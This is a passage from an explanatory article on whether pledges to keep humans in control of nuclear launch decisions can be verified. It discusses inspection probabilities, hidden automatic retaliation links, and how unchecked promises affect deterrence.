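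Inspectors would also have many systems to check. Shanahan says that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. If one of 100 systems contained a forbidden automatic link and inspectors examined 20 at random each year, they would have a 20 per cent chance of examining that system in any one year and a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of doing so within five years. They would also need to recognize the link when they examined the system.

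To prove that its system is not automatic, a government has to rule out a hidden automatic link anywhere in the command system, just as proving that the system is automatic would require ruling out a hidden cancel button. Inspectors might still catch careless violations, and the risk of discovery could discourage others. But inspecting locks and cables would not show whether the officer holding the key thinks about the evidence or simply follows the recommendation on the screen.

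People who work on secret systems can also reveal violations. However, the former Soviet officials who described Perimeter mostly did so years later, and they disagreed about how automatic it was.

### Whether unchecked promises are worth having

Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told reporters that the Shenzhen statement on nuclear war was positive, but that "we need much more than rhetoric." Croucher gives a good reason for scepticism. The leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war on 3 January 2022. Fifty-two days later, Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. Russia kept the literal promise, since it did not start a nuclear war, but it still used the fear of one.

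An unverified pledge may do more good inside the government that makes it. If an engineer proposes connecting a warning system directly to the missiles, a colleague can object that this is against national policy, without needing a foreign inspector. The policy must be clear enough for the colleague to recognize a violation, which is a reason to prefer the longer American sentence to the one from 2024. A president can still change the policy, since the posture review is not a law.

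A pledge may also reassure an adversary. Shanahan thinks that even the perception that a country is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilizing. A pledge alone is weak evidence of human control, because a government that had secretly automated its response could make the same promise. But automatic retaliation can deter only adversaries who suspect it exists, and a promise of human control makes them less likely to suspect it. A government that makes the promise therefore gives up at least the open threat of automatic retaliation.

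A country that fears decapitation may find a pledge without inspections easier to accept than one with strict inspections, because its adversary will never fully believe a pledge it can't check. Suppose the adversary sees a 5 per cent chance that people would retaliate, and the pledge cuts its estimate of the chance that an unstoppable machine exists from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance of retaliation is still 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or nearly 10 per cent, which is just enough to deter the attacker in the worked example. But the adversary would also keep worrying that the machine might exist and mistake a false alarm for an attack. Inspections good enough to end that worry would reduce the chance of retaliation to 5 per cent, and the country would need some other way to deter an attack.
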